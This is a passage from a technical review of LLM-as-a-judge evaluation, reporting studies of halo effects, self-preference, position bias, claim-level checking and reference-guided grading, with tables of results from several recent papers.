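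These raw correlations probably overstate the halo effect, because the models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. An answer from OPT-125M is likely to be worse on correctness, completeness and style, so even a perfect judge's scores on these criteria would be correlated. In the essay audit, controlling for overall quality reduced correlations from 0.48–0.79 to 0.15–0.49.

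A low R² is harder to interpret, because an unbiased judge can have one too. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained variance as "implicit bias", and some of it may be.

One possible reason is that the weights vary from task to task. The judge's instructions were to consider how much each criterion should count "for this particular task", while the regression fits one set of weights to all the questions. For example, a judge might score answers to coding questions by correctness alone and poems by style alone. If each kind of task made up half of the questions and the judge's scores on the two criteria were uncorrelated, R² would be only 0.5, even though the judge had followed its instructions.

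This explanation is hard to reconcile with the high correlations. If the two scores correlate at 0.93, the same judge has an R² of 0.97, because it would reach nearly the same verdicts whichever score it followed. So either the scores within individual comparisons are much less alike than a correlation of 0.93 implies, or the overall verdicts reflect something that the five scores don't capture.

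The part of a judge's verdict that its criterion scores don't explain could reflect random error or a legitimate quality that the rubric leaves out. For example, none of the five criteria covers whether a joke is funny, so a judge that prefers the funnier joke lowers its R² for a good reason. Part of the gap in R² between judges may also come from the software, which recorded "no preference" whenever it could not read a score. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores with reasoning off, and for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Unreadable scores don't fully explain low R² values, since QwQ-32B had an R² of only about 0.39 in a setting where fewer than 1% of its scores were unreadable.

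A high R² from regressing the overall verdict on the criterion scores doesn't rule out bias. If length raises all five criterion scores and the verdict by the same amount, the regression can still fit perfectly. Calculating the total with a formula gives an R² of 1 whatever biases the criterion scores contain. A low R² is a good reason to ignore the judge's overall verdict and use a formula, but measuring bias still requires a consistency test.

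### One call for each criterion, or one for all

If halo arises because the judge writes all its scores in one reply, asking about each criterion in a separate call should reduce it. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This exploratory test was not in the original plan, but it is the most direct evidence that separate calls reduce halo.

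*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether separate calls also make the verdicts more accurate. It gave three judges 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. The pairs formed nine test sets, two with yes-or-no criteria and seven with mostly graded scales. Each judge scored every pair in a separate call, then scored them all again with one call per text that covered that text's whole rubric.

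Three judges and nine test sets gave 27 comparisons of the two formats. In 16, the formats were equally accurate to within 5 percentage points, and 7 were inconclusive. The other four showed a clear difference, two in favor of each format. All six comparisons on yes-or-no criteria were among the 16 ties.

The two gains for whole-rubric calls came on essays by learners of English, where GPT-5.6 Luna matched the human score 5.9 percentage points more often and Gemini 3.8 Flash 6.1 points more often. Only these two differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for making 27 comparisons. Some of the improvement may have come from less severe scoring, since Luna's scores were on average 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 levels too low with whole-rubric calls. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion, which looks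 more like a general shift in scores than better attention to each criterion.

The format did change many individual verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch sent some of the whole-rubric requests a second time to find out how many verdicts would have changed even without a change of format.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed when the same request was repeated | Additional changes between the two formats | Cost of separate calls relative to one call |
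|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 9.5 points | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.4% | 3.5 points | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.1% | 10.3 points | 1.2 times |

The two formats were run eight days apart, so some of the additional changes could come from updates to the models. Feuer and colleagues saw something similar when they had judges rate correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

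Scoring each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as scoring them all together, but cost at most 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, including its reasoning, and the judge writes some for every criterion in either format. Providers also charge less for the parts of a prompt that many requests share.

The halo result and the accuracy result are compatible. If a judge makes as many mistakes on each criterion as before but makes them more independently, the average can improve even though the individual verdicts don't. With five criteria, lowering the correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 reduces the variance of the average by about 27%, from 0.45*s*² to 0.33*s*². Nobody in these experiments measured whether final scores improved by that much. Still, developers have some reason to pay for separate calls if they add up the criteria to get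 a reward, but little if they only need the individual verdicts.

The same formula applies to adding more judges, with *K* as the number of judges. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 most confident errors that Jev, a typed decision model, made on the graded scales. The three judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of the three was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge. Human raters had disagreed about many of the 84 cases, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable verdicts, but this disagreement does not explain all of them.

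### Checking the answer claim by claim

A checklist divides up the standard an answer has to meet, but another popular method has the judge split the answer into claims and check each one against a reference answer. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this works better than a single verdict on the whole answer.

The judge saw a question, a reference and an answer, and labelled the answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four designs, each of which used a single call:

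- **Answer-side:** the judge lists the claims in the answer and checks whether the reference supports each one.
- **Holistic:** the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported details together, without listing claims.
- **Reference-side:** the judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- **Two-sided:** the judge makes both lists.

Two of the datasets test completeness. ASQA has ambiguous questions with a different correct answer for each reading, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a long list. Zhang took 200 questions from each and made two answers per question: a copy of the whole reference, which should count as supported, and a version with only the first half of the answers, which should count as partially supported. A judge that marks every answer as supported is right 50% of the time.

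| Design | ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | QAMPARI, all three judges | Extra tokens compared with holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-side | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 92.8% to 97.5% | 16–19% on ASQA, 42–61% on QAMPARI |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 99.3% to 99.8% | none |
| Reference-side | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 28–29% on ASQA, 63–69% on QAMPARI |
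| Two-sided | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 98.3% to 99.3% | 71–74% on ASQA, 112–146% on QAMPARI |

The answer-side design was the least accurate on both datasets and used more tokens than the holistic one. With this design, GPT-4.1 labeled only 16% of the half answers on ASQA as partial, compared with 87% when it listed the claims in the reference.

Suppose the reference for the sore-throat question makes three claims: do not take the leftover pills, antibiotics do not work against viruses, and see a doctor if the sore throat lasts more than a week. If the judge builds its list of claims from the answer, an answer that makes only the first claim passes with one out of one, because the reference supports that claim. The judge never checks for the missing advice about the doctor. If the judge builds the list from the reference, the same answer covers one of three items.

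Telling the judge to look for omissions did not solve this. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time with both the original answer-side prompt and a version that asked explicitly about completeness. Three versions of the holistic prompt reached 88% to 94%. Making both lists helped less than one might expect, perhaps because the judge still chose the final label and could be swayed by a list on which every claim had passed.

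Checking the answer's claims works better for false statements. In TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, the wrong answers contradict the reference. On this dataset, the answer-side design was right 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 93% to 97% for the holistic design, and its advantage was clear for two of four judges. The reference-side design was about as accurate as the answer-side one, but its prompt doesn't tell the judge to check anything in the answer that goes beyond the reference. The judge could therefore miss an invented claim on a point the reference doesn't cover. A checklist of things an answer should contain has the same gap, which is one reason to include negative criteria.

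These results depend on counting an incomplete answer as a worse one. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the automatic labels on nine, all half answers from ASQA that Zhang considered supported. One gave December 6, 1865 as the date the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified. The reference also covered the amendment's passage, but Zhang considered the shorter answer correct without that.

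On these 60 answers, the reference-side design was the most accurate for every judge under the automatic labels, and the answer-side design was the least accurate. Under Zhang's labels, the order reversed. The answer-side design got 54 or 55 right, the holistic design 52 or 53, and the reference-side design 50 to 52. The margins are tiny, and Zhang's labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. But the reversal follows directly from the nine disputed answers, because the design that is best at noticing omissions loses the most accuracy when omissions are acceptable.

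The reference-side judges were also strict with model-written answers, accepting only 16% to 38% of 100 complete ASQA answers by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of those answers probably did leave out part of the reference, so the rejections can't all be counted as errors. Still, a developer should decide which omissions matter before choosing what the judge will list. If every good answer to the sore-throat question must say when to see a doctor, the checklist should include that requirement. If the developer only wants to rule out false advice, an answer should not lose points for leaving it out.

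## Self-preference and position bias in checklist grading

A judge may favor its own answers even when grading against yes-or-no criteria, which seem to leave little room for favoritism. If a criterion requires an answer to say when to see a doctor, an answer that omits this fails, whoever wrote it. But the judge can overlook the omission, and it may do so more often when it wrote the answer itself.

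### The self-preference ratio

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this by looking only at criteria that an answer really fails. The wrong-pass rate is the share of those criteria that the judge marks as met. The self-preference ratio compares two such rates:

ratio = (wrong-pass rate on the judge's own answers) / (average wrong-pass rate on unrelated models' answers)

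Suppose a judge's own answers fail 20 criteria, and the judge wrongly marks 6 of them as passed (30%). It does the same for 5 of the 50 criteria that one unrelated model's answers fail (10%) and 3 of the 10 that another's fail (30%). These last two rates average 20%, so the ratio is 30/20 = 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with every model has a ratio of 1, even if it misses most failures.

The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family, which have a separate ratio. It weights all unrelated models equally, so the ratio depends on which ones the researchers include. If they included only the first unrelated model, the same judge would have a ratio of 3.

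### Twelve judges on three benchmarks

The team used twelve models both to write answers and to judge them: GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, three Gemma 3 models, three Qwen 3 models and two Llama 4 models. On two of the three benchmarks, code can check whether an answer meets a criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The team also turned 5,685 tests for 177 of LiveCodeBench's programming problems into criteria, so the judge had to say whether a program would pass each test.

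HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. No program can grade it, so the researchers treated the majority verdict of five judges, each from a different model family, as correct.

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio reliably above 1. The table shows seven of the twelve.

| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy | Wrong passes, own programs | Wrong passes, unrelated models' programs | Ratio (95% interval) |
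|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57 to 24.58) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 (4.91 to 7.18) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 (2.03 to 2.42) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 (1.58 to 1.99) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 (1.30 to 1.38) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.07) |

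GPT-5 was also lenient with its relative gpt-oss-120b, with a family ratio of 11.9.

The other benchmarks gave weaker results. On IFEval, eleven judges had a ratio above 1, but the interval clearly excluded 1 only for Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30). On HealthBench, six judges favored themselves, and four, including both Llama models, were reliably harder on their own answers than on other models'.

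Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats on IFEval, using the nine open-weight judges. They counted how often a judge gave a win or a tie to a model that should have lost. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than with a checklist, perhaps because a judge can identify its own answer more easily next to another model's. Direct assessment showed about as little self-preference as a checklist.

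Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all at once. In Sunkavalli's essay test, judging each criterion in a separate call reduced the halo effect, so this method may reduce one bias while slightly increasing the other.

### What a ratio of 20 means

GPT-5 failed 337 tests and, as judge, wrongly passed itself on 128 of them. Those errors added only 2.3 points out of 100 to its score, because there were 5,685 tests in total. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own programs on 29% of the tests, even though its ratio was only 1.34. The ratio measures how unevenly a judge's mistakes are split between its own programs and those of other models, so a very accurate judge can have a high ratio because it makes almost no mistakes about other models.

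GPT-5's two wrong-pass rates differ by 36 percentage points, which is also the largest gap among the twelve judges, so a small denominator is only part of the explanation.

The interval around 20.15 is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual verdicts as if they were independent. But each problem averages about 32 tests, and a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one will tend to pass it on most of them, so the 128 wrong passes could come from a handful of programs.

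The counts on IFEval are small. GPT-5's answers failed 32 criteria, and GPT-5 as judge wrongly marked 7 of them as passed, which gives a ratio of 1.47 with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53. With two fewer mistakes, the ratio would have been 1.05.

### Controls for difficulty

A good model's mistakes are harder to spot than a weak model's. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs on which the twelve judges averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. GPT-5 might therefore miss its own failures because they are subtle.

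To check this, the researchers grouped programs by how accurately the twelve judges graded them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 where average accuracy was 50–60%, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. At 80–90% it was 0 because GPT-5 caught every failure in its own programs. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the 50–60% group, with an interval that includes 1. It stayed high in the easier groups.

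They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Part of the original ratio of 20 therefore comes from including weak models with obvious bugs. The rest is harder to explain this way, although two programs can fail the same test when one has a subtle bug and the other an obvious one.

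A similar control removed most of the self-preference reported in earlier work on pairwise comparison. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than its opponent's, replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

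On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B preferred its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, 7.6 points less often than it preferred other models'. In reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the results stayed statistically significant.

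This problem affects the ratio less because the ratio compares the judge's own failures with other models' failures. GPT-5's result on LiveCodeBench also held when only tests that both models failed were counted, a restriction close to the control that Roytburg and colleagues used.

The self-preference GPT-5 still shows after these controls may not come from recognizing its own work, because a model that overlooks a bug while writing a program may overlook it again while grading. There is also some evidence for recognition. When Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges which programs they had written, the combined ratio was 1.88 for those they correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. But the programs that judges recognize may also differ in other features, such as length. Across all twelve judges, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of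 a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest.

### The effect on medical scores

Pombal and colleagues measured how much self-preference changes a HealthBench score by subtracting the panel's score for each model from the judge's. To remove general leniency, they then subtracted the judge's average difference over all twelve models. By this measure, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9.

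GPT-5 would have placed first without its bonus, because the panel already scored it 8 points above gpt-oss-120b. But only 3.4 points separated third place from sixth, so a bonus of that size could easily reorder those models.

The panel's verdicts are not certain either. GPT-5 was the strongest model on this benchmark, so it may sometimes have been right that its answer met a criterion when the majority disagreed. The panel could also have erred in the other direction, since it included gpt-oss-120b. When the team removed each judge's own family from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26.

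The team then fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts to see which criteria make judges especially lenient toward their own answers. Negative criteria had a small effect, raising the odds of a favorable error by a further 8% when the answer was the judge's own. On a negative criterion, a favorable error means missing a fault that is present, such as advice to try the leftover pills.

Subject matter had larger but less certain effects. Compared with criteria that had no topic label, the odds of a judge favoring its own answer were higher by a further factor of 2.2 for criteria labelled as emergency referrals and 2.1 for global health. The factor for the communication label was 6.5, but the interval runs from 1.1 to 38. The odds did not clearly differ between criteria that assessed accuracy, completeness or communication quality, so the regression gives little reason to think that criteria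 about facts are less prone to self-preference than criteria about style.

### Committees and extra reasoning

A common remedy is to let several judges vote. Pombal and colleagues formed a committee from the largest judge in each family, including GPT-5, and took the majority verdict on every criterion. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, most ratios also fell, but no individual reduction was statistically significant.

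GPT-5 had only one vote of five, yet the committee was about four times as likely to pass a test that GPT-5 had failed as one that an unrelated model had failed. Its vote could break a tie, but the other members must also have missed many of the same failures, which again suggests that GPT-5's bugs are hard to see.

The researchers conclude that accurate members are the main reason a committee helps. Their regression does not really test this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the committee's verdicts. In it, more accurate members actually had higher ratios. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagree most also reduced self-preference on IFEval, which is a cheaper fix if those criteria aren't essential.

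More reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more accurate on IFEval but did not make it less partial. Its accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to between 1.55 and 1.63. The increase in the ratio is uncertain because the intervals are wide, from 0.64 to 1.32 at the default setting and from 1.14 to 2.25 at high effort. GPT-5's ratio was between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting, and every interval included 1.

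The ratio can rise even when reasoning makes the judge better. If Claude's wrong-pass rate fell from 36% to 20% on its own answers and from 37% to 12.5% on other models' answers, its grades would be better for every author, but its ratio would still rise to 1.6.

### Why other experiments disagree

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no self-preference. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers against the official marking standards. Luna gave its own answers 0.874 of full marks on average and Claude's 0.886. Claude gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. If the judges favored their own answers, Claude's answers should have a bigger lead when Claude grades, but their lead was 0.003 with Claude as the judge and 0.012 with Luna.

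The experiment could easily have missed a moderate bias, however. For example, a judge might wrongly award its own answers 9% of the marks they should have lost, and other models' answers 6%, a ratio of 1.5. For an answer that deserves 87% of the marks, this bias adds only 0.13 × 0.03 = 0.004 to the score. An experiment with 24 questions would not detect that, because judges from different families disagreed by about 0.039 on the same answer. Lin also cautions that with only one model per family, the experiment cannot separate self-preference from model identity, so it does not rule out the bias in general.

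A much larger medical experiment found self-preference in every judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then read all eight answers without names, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. The measure of bias is

rank bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the answer's own author)

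On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This self-preference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On a sample of 100 questions, Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria and asked only for a ranking. The average was almost the same, at +1.26. This shows that putting criteria in the prompt isn't enough to control self-preference. The team infers more broadly that rubric design is not an effective way to control it, but their judges could ignore the criteria when they ranked the answers, so the final verdict was holistic in both conditions. The experiment did not test a checklist whose total is calculated by a program.

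The criterion scores mix a judge's bias with its severity, which is why they seem to contradict the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A strict judge can give its own answer a 3.5 where others would give it a 4.25, and still rank it first because it gave every other answer a 3. In another test, on 200 simulated consultations, the criterion scores favored the judge's own model once all judges were put on a common scale.

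Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, rank bias was +1.24 without names and +1.15 with them. Judges apparently respond to something in the answer itself. A model may use the same standard for a good medical answer when it writes and when it judges. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the standard is a good one, and the team has not yet finished comparing the rankings with those of physicians.

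Shared standards and shared blind spots could together explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. A judge has little room for its own taste when it applies an official marking standard, which fits Lin's null result, but a lot when it ranks medical answers. A test for a program leaves no room for taste, but the judge can still repeat its own oversight. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

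It also fails to explain why some judges mark themselves down. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer in equally close pairs by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models favored their own answers, nine did the reverse and three were close to neutral. A judge could score above or below zero because its preferences differ from those of the two scoring judges, regardless of who wrote the answer.

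Yang and colleagues then had four of the judges that favored their own answers choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and by an average of less than 20% for the other three. Splitting the verdict can reduce self-preference, but the benefit varies a lot between judges, and a pairwise choice on "depth" is much less specific than a checklist criterion.

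### Position bias among the options of a rubric

A judge may show position bias even when it grades a single answer, with no second answer to put first. Many rubrics list several scores, typically from 1 to 5, with a description of each. Picking one is a multiple-choice question, as Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, and the judge may prefer an option because of its place in the list.

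To separate an option's position from its score, the researchers showed each judge the same answer with the five score options in ten different orders. These were 1-2-3-4-5, its four rotations (such as 2-3-4-5-1), and the reverse of each. Every score appeared twice in every position, so a judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time, whatever score the answer deserved.

On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. gpt-oss-20b favored the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while gpt-oss-120b was close to even. When the options run in the usual order from 1 to 5, a preference for the last option raises a judge's scores, and reversing the list lowers them.

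Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, that listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order changed between 19% and 46% of scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. For GPT-4o the range was 19% to 28%, and most changes were by a single point.

Position bias persisted when the scale was reduced to two options. Both Gemma judges picked their preferred position about 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. For gpt-oss-20b, the average was about 52%. The options were short descriptions of a low and a high score, so the result may not apply exactly to a plain yes or no. If it does, a fixed order would bias every verdict in the same direction, which matters most for borderline answers.

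When one prompt covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average score on a criterion differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 5 between its best and worst positions in the list, and by 0.8 points in the most extreme case. Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids this problem.

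One way to reduce position bias is to shuffle the options, grade each answer several times and average the scores. One study compared three ways to spend ten gradings per answer: ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the same order ten times. Balanced orders agreed with human scores better than a fixed order in 8 of 12 tests, raising the correlation by up to 0.08, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Developers don't need all ten orders, since three gave roughly two-thirds of the total improvement and five gave about 85%.

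Reordering had a larger effect on which answer won. When judges graded four answers to the same prompt, the winner under the balanced average differed from the winner under the fixed order for 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias can't account for all of these changes, because the winner changed for 21% to 38% of prompts even with gpt-oss-120b, which has almost no position bias. Whole-number scores often produce ties, and averaging over ten orders probably broke many of them.

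Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the bias by about 1%, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias by 8%. Describing the scores in ordinary prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. The best prompt gave the judge two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, and reduced the bias by about a third.

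## Grading against a reference answer

A reference answer gives the judge an example of a good answer, while a checklist lists what one should contain. Without either, the judge has to work out what a good answer would be while reading the one it is grading, and a confident tone or a plausible mistake can sway it. With a reference, the judge can compare the content of the two answers, so length, tone and formatting should matter less. But the reference has its own length, tone and formatting, so the benefit depends on the judge comparing content rather than these features.

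### Key, example or target

In the sore-throat example, the reference makes three claims, about the leftover pills, viruses and when to see a doctor. A model's answer makes all three and adds that trouble breathing needs urgent care.

The grade for an answer that matches the reference's facts but adds a warning depends on how the judge uses the reference. If the judge checks only for factual agreement, the answer passes and the warning makes no difference. If the judge treats the reference as an example of quality and compares how good the two answers are, the warning may put the answer ahead. If the judge rewards similarity to the reference, the warning counts against the answer.

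A reference answer works well as a key for questions with one right answer, such as arithmetic. Using it as a target is riskier, because no answer can score higher than the reference. Many grading prompts mix the three uses without making this explicit.

### The MT-Bench mathematics test

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reference answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had noticed that GPT-4 misgraded elementary problems it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. They had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. They counted a verdict as a failure if GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct.

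| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Chain of thought: GPT-4 solves the problem, then grades | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided: GPT-4 grades with a reference solution | 3 of 20 |

The reference answer was GPT-4's own solution, so it added no outside knowledge. But GPT-4 wrote it in a separate call, before it saw the answers it had to judge. With chain of thought, those answers were already in the prompt, and GPT-4 often repeated their mistakes while solving the problem.

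The test is tiny, so the gap between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, especially since every question appears twice. The fall from 14 is more convincing.

### RefEval and RefMatch

Most requests to an assistant have no single right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether references help with these too. The test used 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets with human preferences, covering instruction following, conversation and summarization. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker open-weight models judged each pair in both orders.

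The team wrote two main prompts. With RefEval, the judge picks the answer that follows the instruction better. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and instructs the judge to check facts against it and consider how closely each answer matches it. With RefMatch, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to the reference. The judge first identifies which aspects of the reference are essential to the instruction, and it should not count shared words or formatting if the answer fails to do what the user asked.

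Both prompts discourage content that goes beyond the reference. RefMatch therefore treats the reference as a target, while RefEval mixes all three uses.

| Prompt | Average accuracy, five datasets | Accuracy, LLMBar-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% | 61.7% |
| Chain of thought, no reference | 71.2% | 60.1% |
| The team's own prompt, no reference | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Basic prompt, reference by the judge itself | 73.3% | 66.7% |
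| Basic prompt, reference by GPT-4o | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| RefMatch, reference by GPT-4o | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval, reference by GPT-4o | 79.1% | 74.9% |

RefEval gained 5.4 percentage points over the team's own reference-free prompt, which is the fairest comparison because the two prompts have much the same wording apart from the reference. Adding GPT-4o's reference to the basic prompt gained only 1.7 points, so these judges apparently needed instructions on how to use it.

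LLMBar-Adversarial is the dataset closest to a test of bias. In its 319 pairs, the worse answer departs from the instruction but has superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone or better formatting. RefEval gained 7.1 points over the reference-free prompt on this dataset. Part of the gain may come from the rule against extra content, which would also make a judge reject a useful addition. Nobody varied tone or length alone, so the result shows that references help against misleading features in general but doesn't measure any one bias.

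Weak judges mostly gained more than strong ones. With RefEval, Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%, while Qwen 2.5 14B lost about a point. Better references also helped more. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from Tulu 2 7B and 85.6% with GPT-4o's. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be knowledge passed from a stronger model to a weaker one. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, RefEval raised its average only from 86.8% to 87.6%, and RefMatch lowered it to 84.6%.

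Shi and colleagues argue that better references would help strong judges too. An expert rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial without seeing the answers being compared, and GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. The team had picked those 23 cases because GPT-4o had misjudged them, so its accuracy on them could not fall. Another table in the paper also lists GPT-4o at 88.9% with its unedited references, which would leave no gain. The other three judges improved by about 2 points each, which is somewhat better evidence, though they probably found many of the same cases hard.

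RefEval also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Some of that increase reflects better accuracy, but judges that use the same reference also pick up the same faults from it, as do judges that use the same checklist.

### Training on reference-guided grades

Shi and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, with references from DeepSeek-V3. References for 60,000 instructions cost about $40. Each model first learned to imitate the references. It then wrote five answers to every instruction and judged all ten possible pairs itself, using the RefEval prompt. The best and worst answers became a training pair for DPO.

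The team measured the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an OpenAI model compares each answer with one by GPT-4. The judge can prefer the trained model's answer, so the GPT-4 answer is a competing answer rather than a reference. The AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
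| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation of the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO with word overlap as the score | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO with reference-free judging | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO with RefEval judging | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

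Judging with references beat judging without them in all four columns, by 2.3 to 5.6 points, although the smallest gain is within the margin of error. It also roughly matched ArmoRM, a reward model of similar size that required training on preference data. Scoring answers by the words they share with the reference did much worse, so the judge evidently does more than reward copied phrases.

Most of the gain from the references came before any judging. For Llama on AlpacaEval, imitating the references added 28.9 points, judging without them added another 13.6, and including them in the judge's prompt added the last 5.6.

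No humans compared the trained models. If the OpenAI judges score DeepSeek-V3's style higher, a model can gain points by writing like DeepSeek-V3, and both stages of training push it toward that style. Style probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because references substantially improved results on coding and mathematics, where content matters most. They helped Qwen less on creative tasks.

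### When the judge writes its own reference

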